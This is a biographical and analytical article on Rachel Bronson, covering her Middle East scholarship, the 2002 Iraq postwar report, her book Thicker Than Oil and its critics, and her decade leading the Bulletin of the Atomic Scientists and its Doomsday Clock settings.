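# Rachel Bronson: from Middle East scholar to head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

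## What did Rachel Bronson do before she led the Bulletin?

Rachel Bronson is an American political scientist who was president and chief executive of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists from February 2015 to January 2025. Before that, she spent almost two decades in think tanks, first as a specialist on the Middle East and later on energy.

The Bulletin is a Chicago nonprofit. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, founded it in 1945. It publishes a website and a magazine on nuclear risk, climate change and what it calls disruptive technologies, which include artificial intelligence and biological research. Its symbol, the Doomsday Clock, began in 1947 as a magazine cover by the painter Martyl Langsdorf, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. Midnight stands for a man-made catastrophe. A panel of outside experts, the Science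 and Security Board, now decides each year how close to midnight to set the hands.

### Education and first posts

Bronson grew up in northern New Jersey in a household with little interest in politics. Matthew De George, who profiled her in December 2021 for the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine, traces her interest in the Middle East to the sabbatical year her father, a mathematics professor, spent in Israel at the time of the 1982 Lebanon War. She studied history at Pennsylvania and graduated in 1990. Much of the scholarship she read there described the region through the European powers that had drawn its borders. She thought this left out centuries of tribal, religious and cultural history that explained much of how people in the region dealt with one another.

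Bronson wrote her senior thesis on the Baghdad Pact, the 1955 alliance of Turkey, Iraq, Britain, Pakistan and Iran against Soviet influence. Her doctoral dissertation in political science at Columbia University covered Syrian foreign policy from 1958, when Syria entered a short-lived union with Egypt, to 1967, when it fought Israel in the Six-Day War. In both subjects, the Cold War overlapped with rivalries among Middle Eastern states.

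She received her doctorate in 1997 and chose think tanks over a university career. She told De George that she wanted time to think and write about matters still open to influence. Her first post was at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, where she worked on political and military affairs. According to *Rachel Bronson*, the Bulletin's staff biography, she was also a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs and an adjunct professor at Columbia. In September 1999 she became director of Middle East studies at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York membership body and think tank, and stayed until April 2006.

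### After 11 September 2001

From her apartment in Brooklyn, Bronson watched the World Trade Center fall. Until that day, she told De George, foreign-policy think tanks had to persuade Americans that distant events mattered to them. Overnight everyone was interested, and the think tanks had to decide what to do with that interest. Journalists wanted someone to explain how Saudi Arabia could be both a close American ally and the home of most of the hijackers. Bronson joined a panel for *Rolling Stone*, advised NBC News and appeared on programmes as different as "PBS NewsHour" and "The Daily Show".

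Much of her policy work in these years dealt with what an army should do in a country after it has won. In *When soldiers become cops*, published in the Council's journal, *Foreign Affairs*, Bronson (2002) discussed the use of troops as police. She returned to the subject in July 2003 before the 9/11 Commission, the national inquiry into the attacks. There, in *Challenges within the Muslim World*, Bronson (2003) offered postwar Germany as the precedent. The United States kept more than 200,000 troops in its sector, and commanders ordered about 30,000 of them to retrain as a constabulary, a force that is part army and part police. These soldiers patrolled the borders and kept order, using horses and motorcycles. She said Germany was also the easy case because it had a democratic past and a culture that many Americans knew. The United States had made no such commitment to Iraq or Afghanistan.

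In a talk in New York that Bronson introduced, Robert Perito, a former diplomat who had helped run a Justice Department programme for training foreign police, objected that soldiers make bad police. Perito (2004), in *Where is the Lone Ranger When We Need Him?*, recalled a mixed patrol during the Los Angeles riots of the 1990s. A police officer asked the marines beside him to cover him while he went into a building, and they shot the front off it. Perito wanted a separate American force, trained for the work. His position was closer to Bronson's than it looks, because the German constabulary consisted of retrained soldiers, and Bronson was not proposing to use ordinary infantry as police.

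In her introduction, she also predicted that after Iraq and Afghanistan, Americans would stop arguing about whether to help rebuild countries after wars and argue only about how. That prediction proved wrong. When President Joe Biden defended the withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021, he said that nation-building was never supposed to have been the mission there.

### The Iraq report

In late 2002 the Council on Foreign Relations and Rice University's Baker Institute, a policy research centre in Texas, convened a working group on what should happen in Iraq if the United States invaded. Two senior diplomats, Edward Djerejian and Frank Wisner, chaired it. Bronson and Andrew Weiss, a currency strategist, directed the project and helped write its findings. The Council released them on 18 December and had them in print by late January, about two months before the invasion.

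The group took no position on whether to go to war. *Guiding Principles for U.S. Post-Conflict Policy in Iraq* (Djerejian, Wisner and colleagues, 2003) argued that managing the country afterwards would matter more than the fighting, and that the United States "may lose the peace, even if it wins the war". The group proposed three phases. First, a coalition commander would run an emergency government with Iraqi advisers for up to two months. Next, an Iraqi government would run the country under United Nations supervision for between three months and two years. A fully sovereign Iraqi government would then take over. The group wanted officials to treat these durations as estimates and to move on only when they had met each phase's objectives.

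The main recommendations were specific:

- The White House should appoint a single coordinator for Iraq, with a deputy to explain American aims to the public in Iraq and abroad.
- Troops should switch quickly from combat to keeping order, since revenge and score-settling would otherwise reduce the country to chaos.
- The coalition should demobilise the Republican Guard and the intelligence services but keep the regular army, without its top leadership, and retrain part of it for internal security.
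- Washington should not install a government dominated by exiles, which Iraqis would regard as illegitimate.
- Iraq should become a federation of provinces, with borders that did not follow ethnic or religious lines.
- Iraqis should keep control of their own oil.

The group also argued against the idea that oil would pay for everything. Iraq was earning about $10 billion a year from oil, and most of that already went to food, medicine and other basic needs. Estimates for reconstruction ran from $25 billion to $100 billion, with $20 billion for electricity alone. Iraq couldn't simply pump more, because its production capacity was falling by 100,000 barrels a day each year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Panel’s Recommendations on Iraq After Saddam* (2002), the press release for the report, estimated that returning to the 1990 level would take 18 months to three years.

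Several of the warnings came true within weeks of the fall of Baghdad. Looters stripped the ministries, tore out the plumbing and wiring, and burned what was left. Jay Garner, the retired general in charge of reconstruction, had planned to send his teams to meet the staff at their desks. By Perito's account, Garner could not get permission to enter for 14 days, and by then no working ministries were left. The group had also thought a long occupation would probably bring guerrilla attacks, at least on troops guarding oil installations. By June, Bronson was telling Congress that guerrilla tactics had begun to appear in western Iraq.

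The occupation authorities went against the group's advice on both the army and the exiles. They disbanded the army, and they filled the Iraqi Governing Council, a consultative body, with returned exiles whom many Iraqis saw as unrepresentative. On its page for the report by Djerejian and colleagues, the Council on Foreign Relations later called the report prescient and a rebuttal to anyone who claimed that nobody could have foreseen the trouble. The Council was praising its own work, but the claim holds for these two points, because the December 2002 text plainly gives both pieces of advice.

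Other parts have held up less well. The group assumed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and ranked finding them second among the urgent tasks, but American searchers found no stockpiles. The weapons inspector David Kay, a member of the group, went on to lead that search, and in January 2004 he told the Senate that almost everyone had been wrong, himself included. The group also assumed a fairly short war and said openly that it had not considered worst cases, such as American forces getting bogged down in Iraq. Its advice was therefore useful for the first summer of the occupation but of little use in the years of insurgency that followed. Bronson was one of two directors working under two chairmen, so any credit or blame belongs to the whole group.

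### Testimony in 2003

Her own views are clearer in her testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 11 June 2003. In *Transforming Iraq's Economy*, Bronson (2003) treated public order as the first economic problem. Iraqis were staying at home because they feared for their families and property. Missing documents and stolen equipment were holding up repairs, including those needed to get oil flowing. She argued that the rest of the recovery would fall behind schedule until people could go back to work.

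She also updated the cost estimates. Before the war, a Council task force had estimated that a stability force of 75,000 American troops would cost at least $15 billion a year. By June, about 150,000 were in Iraq at a cost of more than $3 billion a month, and the hope of cutting that number to 30,000 by autumn had gone. By comparison, the administration had requested a single sum of $1.7 billion for reconstruction. Germany, by her figures, had received about $8 billion in 2003 dollars under the Marshall Plan. The working group had estimated Iraq's foreign debt at more than $60 billion; she now put it at $100 billion to $200 billion.

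Bronson had moved some way from the report on the question of how the United States should handle the occupation. The working group wanted the United States in the background, with a UN-supervised Iraqi government in place within months, because its members feared that a long occupation would confirm suspicions about American motives. In June Bronson praised the administration for delaying the choice of an interim Iraqi authority. She said a quick handover would either bring back the old elite or produce a regime that Iraqis saw as a puppet. A month later she told the 9/11 Commission that Washington should have announced at the outset that 150,000 troops would stay indefinitely, and that this would have allowed them to leave sooner. She argued that Washington's reluctance to commit to public order from the start had emboldened the opposition and was drawing troublemakers into Iraq from neighbouring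 countries. She did not address the working group's equally plausible worry that a large and lasting foreign army creates enemies of its own.

The rest of her statement to the Commission on 9 July went well beyond Iraq. The 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2003) lists her panel as "The Challenge within the Muslim World". Many commentators at the time interpreted the attacks using the "clash of civilizations", the political scientist Samuel Huntington's thesis that conflict after the Cold War would run along cultural lines. Bronson told the commissioners that the struggle was political and economic. She saw some good news in this, because a government can respond to a political grievance more easily than it can overcome a cultural difference. But she promised no easy remedies, because the policies that caused the grievances had been adopted for good reasons and had strong support at home.

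Bronson based her argument on past American policy. In the 1980s, American leaders built up religious radicals in Afghanistan to bring down the Soviet Union. She thought they would almost certainly have done the same even if they had known the consequences, including the deaths on 11 September. From the 1950s, the United States declined to press its allies on domestic reform, even when British ministers begged it to use its influence with the Saudi royal family. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, later cited that record to attract recruits. After the Cold War, the United States largely withdrew from Afghanistan and Pakistan, leaving large numbers of weapons in both countries.

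Among allied governments, Israel and Egypt had supported Islamist groups as a counterweight to secular opponents, and the Gulf states had paid for schools and mosques across the world without controlling what they taught. Several governments then used the Islamist opposition they had encouraged as an excuse for emergency rule, which drove more people into that opposition.

Bronson cited a Pew Research Center survey in which the share of Indonesians with a favourable view of the United States fell from 61% to 15% in a year. She used it to show how fast goodwill had declined, but it also supports her main argument, since a culture does not change that quickly. A follower of Huntington might reply that a war in a Muslim country had only exposed an older divide. Bronson moved partway towards this view when she said that political and economic problems in the region were becoming entwined with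 faith and national identity. She feared that American policymakers who accepted the cultural explanation would make it true by abandoning the people in the region who still sided with them.

She therefore recommended active American mediation between Israelis and Palestinians, with plans ready for the predictable violence intended to wreck it. She also wanted a serious commitment to rebuilding Iraq and Afghanistan, and more attention to jobs and schooling in friendly countries. A senior Saudi official had told her in 2000 that unemployment was the kingdom's greatest security threat. She said that cutting off money for radical religious schools would not be enough, because many parents chose them for the hot meals and lodging. Finally, she asked for public diplomacy that conveyed foreign worries to Washington as well as American explanations abroad. Before the invasion, many people in the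 Middle East had feared that the United States had no serious plan for the aftermath, and American officials had dismissed the fear.

### The Chicago Council, 2007 to 2015

Bronson left the Council on Foreign Relations in New York in 2006, the year she published *Thicker Than Oil*, her history of US-Saudi relations. In January 2007 she became vice president of studies at the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a nonpartisan think tank, a post she held for eight years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which she later led and still advises, credits her with turning the Chicago Council into a publisher of influential policy reports and getting it onto a list of leading think tanks to watch. The local business magazine *Crain's Chicago Business* named her one of its 20 women to watch in 2008.

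Bronson widened her focus from Saudi Arabia to the geopolitics of energy, and she taught a course called "Global Energy" at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. The subject was close to her earlier work. In a long addendum on oil in the Iraq report, Djerejian and colleagues considered whether a new government in Baghdad would leave OPEC, the exporters' cartel, to sell as much oil as it liked. They doubted it, partly because Saudi Arabia could punish Iraq by flooding the market and driving down the price. In her testimony to the Joint Economic Committee, Bronson had dwelt on the dangers of depending on one commodity, including corruption, monopoly and too few jobs. She still holds a fellowship in energy and geopolitics at the Chicago Council.

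The move to Chicago also brought her into contact with the Bulletin, which had its offices at the University of Chicago, and with its executive director, Kennette Benedict. Bronson succeeded Benedict in 2015.

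## What does Thicker Than Oil argue, and does the argument hold?

In *Thicker Than Oil*, Bronson (2006) argues that the partnership between the United States and Saudi Arabia rested on a shared hostility to communism, Saudi Arabia's location, and its religious standing as the home of Mecca, as well as on oil. The usual account, "oil for security", describes a bargain in which the Saudis keep oil flowing at reasonable prices and the Americans protect the kingdom from attack. Bronson accepts that this bargain exists but argues that it can't explain why the two governments became so close.

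Bronson worked from State Department archives, other declassified documents and interviews with American and Saudi officials. One of her sources, Robert Jordan, the American ambassador in Riyadh from 2001 to 2003, also endorsed the book. The book came out in April 2006, although one Council on Foreign Relations page gives the release date as December. The Council's announcement, dated 6 April, invited people to a launch party in New York on 10 April, and the Belfer Center also listed the book as an April release.

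### The case against "oil for security"

Bronson argues that oil doesn't explain American friendships, because Washington was not on good terms with the large producers other than Saudi Arabia. It had formal relations with Iraq, which had the second-largest proven reserves after Saudi Arabia, for only six years from 1967 to 2003. It kept sanctions on Iran for 25 years and on Libya for 19. It got on well with Jordan, Israel and, after 1973, Egypt, all of which had much less oil.

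Saudi Arabia is an unusual producer, though. When Bronson was writing, it held about 85% of the world's spare capacity, so it could quickly replace supply that a war, a strike or a hurricane had cut off elsewhere. She answers that good relations with the Saudis allowed Washington to punish other producers, and that those relations still need explaining. This is only partly convincing, because a country that wants stable prices needs one reliable friend with spare capacity more than it needs a dozen ordinary suppliers. Washington could therefore quarrel with Iraq and Libya and still have a policy built around oil. Comparing Saudi Arabia with those countries shows that oil was not enough to win American friendship, but not that the Saudis could have won it without oil.

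The timing of the friendship gives her better evidence. In the late 1950s Washington tried to turn the Saudi king into a leader of Muslims worldwide, which made sense as a move against communism but little as oil policy. Relations were exceptionally close in the 1980s, even as oil prices fell sharply and Saudi debts mounted. The Saudis also spent billions of dollars on anti-communist causes abroad. Bronson quotes a 1978 *Newsweek* report that they were putting $2.5 billion a year into Egypt's economy, which helped end Soviet influence there. According to the same report, they were also paying Morocco, which helped Zaire repel an invasion by communist rebels. Oil supplied the money but did not determine how Saudi rulers would spend it. They feared Soviet-backed neighbours, and their legitimacy at home depended on a bargain with clerics, which made an atheist superpower a natural enemy.

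Even so, oil and anti-communism are hard to separate. When President Jimmy Carter pledged in 1980 to defend the Persian Gulf by force, he was reacting to the Soviet army in Afghanistan and protecting a shipping route for much of the world's oil.

### The Cold War partnership and its costs

Bronson's history begins with King Abdul Aziz, the founder of modern Saudi Arabia, who gave an American firm drilling rights in 1933. Edward Walker, a former US ambassador to Israel and Egypt, noted in *Beyond the Noise*, his review for The Forward, that the king did so because he trusted the Americans for not being British.

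Pacific Standard's review, *The Inconvenient Alliance*, describes the main deals that followed. In 1950 Aramco, the American-owned company that held the Saudi concession, agreed to split its profits equally with the kingdom. A loophole in the American tax code let the company subtract the payments from its tax bill, so money that would have gone to the US Treasury went to the Saudis instead. In 1951 the two governments signed a mutual defence agreement, and the United States built bases in the kingdom and agreed to train its forces. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson promised King Faisal that he would not let Saudi Arabia be "gobbled up by the Communists".

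American arms sales to Saudi Arabia then rose from $305 million in 1972 to $5 billion in 1975, despite the Arab oil embargo of 1973. These figures fit more than one theory, because oil prices had roughly quadrupled in the meantime, giving the Saudis far more to spend and the Americans a strong reason to sell them something in return.

The joint covert operations support Bronson's thesis more directly. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States and Saudi Arabia funded and armed the mujahideen, the Afghan guerrillas who eventually forced the Soviet army out. Under President Ronald Reagan, American intelligence officials also relied heavily on Saudi money for secret anti-communist operations elsewhere, especially in Central America.

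Bronson argues that these methods helped create the jihadist movement that later attacked both countries. To build support at home and resist enemies abroad, the royal family catered to the most radical part of its clergy. From the 1950s it set up religious institutions that spread a fundamentalist form of Islam across the world. Washington accepted this, and at times encouraged it, because the preaching was also anti-communist. *Beyond Petroleum*, a review from the Washington think tank Brookings, singles out her account of 1979, when militants seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca, the shah of Iran fell and the Soviets entered Afghanistan. Fahd, then crown prince, responded by tolerating more religious extremism than he might otherwise have done.

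Walker saw some of this happen as deputy head of the American embassy in Riyadh from 1984 to 1988. He recalled that in those few years the embassy went from requiring its women to wear Western dress to requiring them to follow Saudi practice. He took the argument further than Bronson, who called the Reagan and first Bush years a high point in the relationship. Walker suspected that Fahd had to surrender domestic policy to the clerics because he gave the Americans everything they asked for abroad, and he doubted that the short-term gains were worth it.

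A history of two governments can show that they armed and financed radicals, but not how many young men would have become radicals anyway. This makes it hard to tell how much of modern jihadism the book's account explains. In her teaching notes for the book, Bronson invites students to weigh that account against globalisation, economic dislocation and changes in theology.

Bronson describes a slow decline in relations after the end of the Cold War removed the shared enemy. Her most striking evidence dates from 27 August 2001, when Prince Bandar, the Saudi ambassador, brought a message from Crown Prince Abdullah to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser. Abdullah was angry that the United States would not intervene in the violence between Israelis and Palestinians. He said he could not continue dealing with Washington and would make his own decisions. Bandar did not say what that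 meant, and it could have been anything from less money for American projects to a new oil embargo. President George W. Bush wrote back promising to re-examine his policy, and the two sides arranged a meeting for 13 September.

By then, hijackers had killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, and 15 of the 19 were Saudis. Bronson uses the August message against the popular theory that the Bush family's friendship with the Saudi royals governed American policy. The message is good evidence against that theory but weaker evidence about the Cold War, because the dispute was over Israel, which the two governments had also quarrelled about while the Soviet Union still existed.

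### Her advice

In Bronson's view, American policymakers could either distance themselves from a Saudi regime that many Americans considered corrupt and illegitimate, or engage with it and push for more moderate policies. She expected distance to discredit the pragmatists in Riyadh, strengthen the clerics and lead the Saudis to turn to China for weapons. She also expected American forces to lose their transport routes to the Gulf. Engagement might fail too, she wrote, but it would leave Washington no worse off.

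That last claim is too simple, because by Bronson's own account, earlier close engagement helped spread the radicalism that both countries were now fighting.

However, Bronson also wanted Washington to press the Saudis, above all to stop funding mosques, schools and other institutions abroad that promoted intolerance and anti-Americanism. In return, Washington would consult Riyadh on Iraq and take an active part in Israeli-Palestinian peacemaking, as she had already urged before the 9/11 Commission. She supported congressional hearings on Saudi financial controls but opposed gestures that she thought would only weaken Saudi pragmatists, such as a petition against the kingdom's entry to the World Trade Organization and an amendment aimed at a $25,000 grant for training Saudi officers.

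In the teaching notes, Bronson calls political reform inside Saudi Arabia a "second order priority". She thought reform would benefit the whole region, but reported that Saudi reformers themselves feared a hasty push, which might strengthen religious radicals, as in Iran and Algeria, or bring chaos, as in Iraq. She preferred indirect pressure, such as trade rules that would give the king cover to cut subsidies to the princes.

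### What the reviewers disputed

Most reviewers praised the research. The Brookings reviewer called the book a gem, and Brooks Wrampelmeier, in *Middle East Policy*, found it "important and timely". Wrampelmeier and Walker had both served as American diplomats in Saudi Arabia. The hostile review came from an academic, Robert Vitalis of the University of Pennsylvania, who had written a critical history of Aramco. It appeared in *Middle East Report*, the magazine of the independent research group MERIP.

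Vitalis granted that Bronson had refuted the idea that oil was Washington's only motive, but complained that she barely touched on oil policy after 1973, as if American officials had stopped caring about it. The objection is serious because nobody can judge how much anti-communism added without knowing what the same officials were doing about oil. Walker thought she was right to give oil little space, since it had caused little friction apart from the embargoes of 1956, 1967 and 1973. But a lack of friction could equally mean that both sides were satisfied with the bargain.

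Vitalis also rejects the idea of "oil for security", and more thoroughly than Bronson does. According to a review for Air University Press, his later book *Oilcraft* treats the supposed bargain as a product of "magical thinking" about oil.

He also accused her of writing as if she had discovered things that he and other contributors to *Middle East Report* had described years earlier. He has a point about the thesis. The *Newsweek* report she quotes shows that Saudi spending against communism was public knowledge in 1978, and even the admiring Brookings reviewer thought the argument "not so radical" to anyone who remembered the Cold War. The book's new material is in its documents and interviews.

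Their disagreement over the covert wars is mainly moral. Vitalis had wanted to expose Saudi payments to men such as Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, and the Angolan rebel Jonas Savimbi, to discredit American claims to support democracy and the rule of law. He thought Bronson wanted readers to admire the same operations as successes. She does count them as services that Washington valued, but she gives great weight to their harmful consequences, chiefly jihadism. Vitalis was also thinking of the people living under the dictators.

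He was careless in at least one place, where he wrote that Bronson had not foreseen a "Shiite crescent", a belt of Iranian influence across the region. In her closing pages, as the Council on Foreign Relations reproduces them, Bronson names this fear and says it is troubling Riyadh.

*Pacific Standard*'s reviewer found the treatment of 11 September thin and thought Bronson had merely listed Saudi counter-terrorism reforms. Her list is more critical of the Saudis than that suggests. Brookings quotes her complaint that they had policed their own charities but exempted major Islamic organisations from the new controls by classing them as multilateral bodies. But these points concern money and don't explain why so many of the hijackers were Saudis.

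The Brookings reviewer thought the book's main weakness was its modest programme for reform. The reviewer wanted a bolder picture of where the kingdom should go, because unemployment was high, schools still taught hatred and a new generation of princes was about to take over. One of that generation, Mohammed bin Salman, a grandson of Abdul Aziz, became crown prince in 2017, curbed the religious police and let women drive. He also jailed critics, including women who had campaigned for the right to drive, and American intelligence concluded that he had approved the operation that killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. Social change came faster than Bronson's step-by-step approach implied, but it came from the palace and brought no political opening. A more ambitious American plan might not have changed that.

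### Dependence on American protection

Vitalis thought the book's fatal flaw was that Bronson did not explain why the Saudis keep cooperating with Washington. He argued that the ruling family needs American protection to survive and so cannot risk breaking with the United States, which means the alliance takes less effort to maintain than its supporters believe. Bronson argued the opposite at a Middle East Institute conference in November 2006, where she criticised the belief that oil would sustain the relationship without any effort.

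The book does cover Saudi dependence. In one story, which Bronson got from Jordan, Fahd showed his security officers film of the American airlift to Israel during the 1973 war and told them that only the United States could save the kingdom in the same way. But Bronson largely fails to account for this weakness when she warns about what the Saudis might do if Washington pushed them too hard, and Vitalis is right on that point.

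Events since then support his point about dependence more than his view of what it achieves. In 2019 an Iranian-backed drone attack hit Saudi oil plants, and the United States did little in response. Brookings' *How the Iran war will change the Middle East* links that failure to the Gulf states' later reluctance to confront Iran. The Saudis still asked Washington for a binding promise, and in November 2025 President Donald Trump said the two countries had agreed on a defence accord, according to The Soufan Center (2025).

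Within months, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, which struck every Gulf monarchy with missiles and drones. One Decision's *For the Gulf, There May Be No Clear Alternative to Washington* (2026) drew the conclusion in its title from the war. Yet CSIS's *How the Iran War Weighs on the U.S.-Saudi Partnership* describes Riyadh turning to other suppliers, including Ukraine for defences against drones, as American stocks ran short. The Saudis still have no substitute for the United States, but they have won large concessions from it and have not become obedient.

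### What Bronson has written since 2025

When the book came out, Bronson told Bernard Gwertzman in a Council on Foreign Relations interview that U.S.-Saudi relations would "muddle through" but would not again be as close as in the Cold War. For years this looked right. *Saudi Arabia in the Emerging World Order* (Chivvis, Miller and Geaghan‑Breiner, 2023) described a relationship that had grown complicated as the United States moved away from Saudi oil, and that the war in Ukraine had strained further. The paper also suggests that oil had done more to keep the two countries together than Bronson allowed.

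She revised her forecast after the crown prince visited Washington in November 2025. In her Bulletin article *The pomp, circumstance, benefits, and costs of the trillion-dollar US-Saudi Investment Summit*, Bronson (2025) judged the relationship stronger than at any time since the late 1970s and early 1980s. She attributed this to overlapping interests, as she had in 2006, but the interests were new. The Trump administration wanted partners in artificial intelligence and an edge over China. Saudi Arabia had the money, land and energy for data centres, and was already investing $21 billion in them. It also had minerals, and the Pentagon and an American company agreed to help build a rare-earths refinery there, when China did 91% of the world's rare-earth refining.

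Her method of explanation therefore holds up better than her prediction. The new account gives energy a large role but leaves out religion, which explained so much in the book.

Bronson was sceptical of the White House's trillion-dollar figure, noting that experts could not reproduce the arithmetic. Martin (2025), in *MBS brings home a 'Saudi First' agenda from US visit*, reported that the agreements signed at the summit were worth about $270 billion by the Saudis' own count. The Middle East Institute (2025) pointed out that the crown prince had set no timetable for a pledge almost as large as his country's annual output. Bronson was more concerned that the two governments had not explained how they would keep sensitive data and technology from China, or whether the Saudis would be allowed to enrich uranium. She also warned that data centres could draw energy away from local people, and that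 Saudi mining ventures could give American firms indirect access to minerals in countries under brutal rulers.

In spring 2026 the United Arab Emirates left OPEC. It had been aiming to produce 5 million barrels a day, but OPEC's rules had held it to about 3.2 million. In *Beyond OPEC*, Bronson (2026) again looked for causes beyond oil, and traced the break to years of rivalry with Saudi Arabia, including the two countries' support for opposing sides in Yemen and Sudan. She warned that the break would undo three decades of American work to build a common Gulf defence. But she also wrote that American presidents had engaged with the Saudis "precisely because OPEC's capacity to calibrate oil supply stabilizes prices". That gives oil a larger part in the US-Saudi relationship than she gave it 20 years earlier.

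On 22 July the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear agreement that could let the Saudis enrich their own uranium. In *What the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal Means for Global Nonproliferation*, an interview with the Chicago Council, Bronson (2026) saw large commercial and strategic gains for the United States, because a country that buys reactors ties itself to the supplier for 40 to 80 years. But she called the deal "a terrible precedent". Only about 14 countries can enrich uranium. The Emirates had given up the right to do so in their own agreement with Washington, and could now ask to renegotiate. Russia and China would have less reason to demand strict inspections from their customers.

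Bronson said that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, appeared to have no part in the agreement, though the details were not yet public. This went too far, because American law requires agency safeguards on all nuclear material transferred under such agreements, as the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* explains. Washington did drop its demand for more intrusive inspections under a set of rules called the Additional Protocol.

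Her worry about enrichment has held up better. She told the Chicago Council that power stations need uranium enriched to about 3 to 5%, and weapons about 90%. The Arms Control Association (2026), which reviewed the text, reported in September that the agreement could permit enrichment of up to 20%. She did not think the Saudis were rushing to get a bomb, since they could get one more easily through their ally Pakistan. She thought they mainly wanted to show Iran that they could match its programme.

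## How did she come to lead the Bulletin, and what was her part in the Doomsday Clock?

By 2015 Bronson's study of Saudi Arabia had led her to energy, and from there to nuclear power in the Middle East. On 2 February that year, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) announced that she would become its executive director and publisher later that month. She succeeded Kennette Benedict, who was retiring after nine years in the post. The job covered publishing, events and public communications, including announcements about the Doomsday Clock.

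Bronson had no part in the latest of those announcements, which came days before her appointment. The Science and Security Board moved the hand from five to three minutes to midnight, citing unchecked climate change and the modernisation of nuclear arsenals.

### The appointment

Lee Francis, who chaired the Governing Board, cited Bronson's knowledge of global policy and her management and communications skills. Robert Rosner, a nuclear power expert who co-chaired the Science and Security Board, stressed her background in energy, from Canada's tar sands to the future of American nuclear plants at a time of cheap natural gas. The Bulletin's editor-in-chief, John Mecklin, expected her to speed up the business and editorial progress of the previous year. None of them presented her as a nuclear weapons specialist.

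Bronson gave her own reasons for taking the job in June, in Carnegie Corporation's *Q&A with Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists chief, Rachel Bronson* (2015). The interviewer worked for a foundation that helps fund the Bulletin, so the questions were friendly. She said the Bulletin's subjects could not be more topical. Six powers were negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme, the United States was deciding how to modernise its arsenal, Russia was becoming a leading supplier of reactors, and cyberattacks had become a leading concern of military planners. She connected this to her earlier work by noting that the Saudis had a huge stake in whether their neighbours acquired nuclear power and possibly nuclear weapons. She wanted the Bulletin to do more outside the United States, especially in the Middle East and Asia.

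The Clock also impressed her. She said that in all her years at think tanks, she had never seen anything like the coverage and debate that followed its move to three minutes to midnight.

Bronson was still executive director and publisher in January 2017, according to NPR's *The Doomsday Clock is now 30 seconds closer to midnight* (2017). On 25 January 2018, she signed her preface to the annual Clock statement as president and CEO. Her title changed between those dates, although her Bulletin biography uses the later title for the whole decade.

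### How the board sets the time

Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's co-founder and editor, consulted advisers and set the Clock himself until his death in 1973. The organisation's board then took over. The present arrangement dates from 2008, when a vote split the old Board of Directors in two, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board*. The Governing Board became the trustees, and the Science and Security Board became responsible for the Clock.

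The board meets each November. While Bronson led the Bulletin, she opened the discussion by asking whether humanity was safer or at greater risk than the year before, and then whether it was safer or at greater risk than in all the earlier years of the Clock. The second question allows the board to compare eras, as it did in 2018, when it judged the danger to be as great as in 1953.

The experts then talk for days. Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force major general on the board, told De George that they follow no set path but eventually agree on whether to change the time, and then in which direction and by how much. They also consult the Board of Sponsors, a separate group that included nine Nobel laureates in 2024. Mecklin turned the members' contributions into a single statement, and the Bulletin announced the result in January.

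The board sets the Clock without a formula. In The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, Bronson said that many members work with data and models in their own research, but that the setting is a judgment. In a 2021 interview that Esquire later republished as *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (Esquire Singapore, 2026), she said the board asks scientists to put nuance aside and say whether things are getting better or worse, which she called "very, very uncomfortable". They must weigh nuclear risk against climate change, artificial intelligence and laboratory safety, and no member is an expert in all of these.

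Bronson introduced topics and brought the experts back to the point when discussion stalled. De George compared her to a traffic cop. She told him "I am not the expert" on many of the issues, but that she knew an expert when she saw one.

The division of labour was not quite this clear. The Bulletin's list of its Science and Security Board included Bronson, Jerry Brown, the former governor of California and the Bulletin's executive chair, and 16 other people. In interviews, she often said "we" when discussing a decision. But the official statements attribute the clock's settings to the board, and neither Latiff nor De George describes her as arguing for a particular time.

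### The settings from 2016 to 2025

The board announced ten settings in these years. It moved the hand five times, always towards midnight.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 minutes (unchanged) | The probability of a global catastrophe had not fallen |
| 2017 | 2½ minutes | Failure to deal with nuclear weapons and climate change; rising nationalism |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | North Korea's weapons programme; threats between its leader and President Trump; American retreat from diplomacy |
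| 2019 | 2 minutes (unchanged) | Nuclear modernisation; carbon emissions rising again |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Collapse of arms control; weak action on climate; state disinformation |
| 2021 | 100 seconds (unchanged) | The pandemic; new American steps on climate and arms control not enough to move the hand back |
| 2022 | 100 seconds (unchanged) | Continuing dangers, including, by Bronson's later account, growing tension before the war in Ukraine |
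| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mainly the war in Ukraine |
| 2024 | 90 seconds (unchanged) | Wars in Ukraine and Gaza; nuclear build-ups; record heat; biological research and artificial intelligence |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course despite clear signs of danger |

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* records the Clock's moves. *It Is 2 Minutes to Midnight*, a copy of an earlier version by the Indian disarmament group CNDP, includes the reason the Clock did not move in 2016. In the Bulletin's *A new abnormal* (2019), the board used the title phrase to make clear that an unchanged time was not good news.

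Over the decade the hand moved just over half the distance to midnight that had remained at the start, in steps of 30, 30, 20, 10 and finally one second. The board argued in 2025 that even a one-second move should count as a sign of extreme danger because the world was already so close to catastrophe. That argument explains the hand's position but gives little indication of how much worse 2024 had been than 2023.

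Bronson's explanation of the 2017 move does not fit the dates. She told The Walrus that 2016 had promised progress, with the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement, but that the Clock went forward instead of back because Donald Trump won the presidency and took the United States out of both. The board moved the hand in January 2017, months before Trump announced the withdrawal from Paris and more than a year before he left the Iran deal. At the time, NPR reported that the board attributed the move to the year's failures to deal with nuclear weapons and climate change, amid strident nationalism, including in the American presidential campaign.

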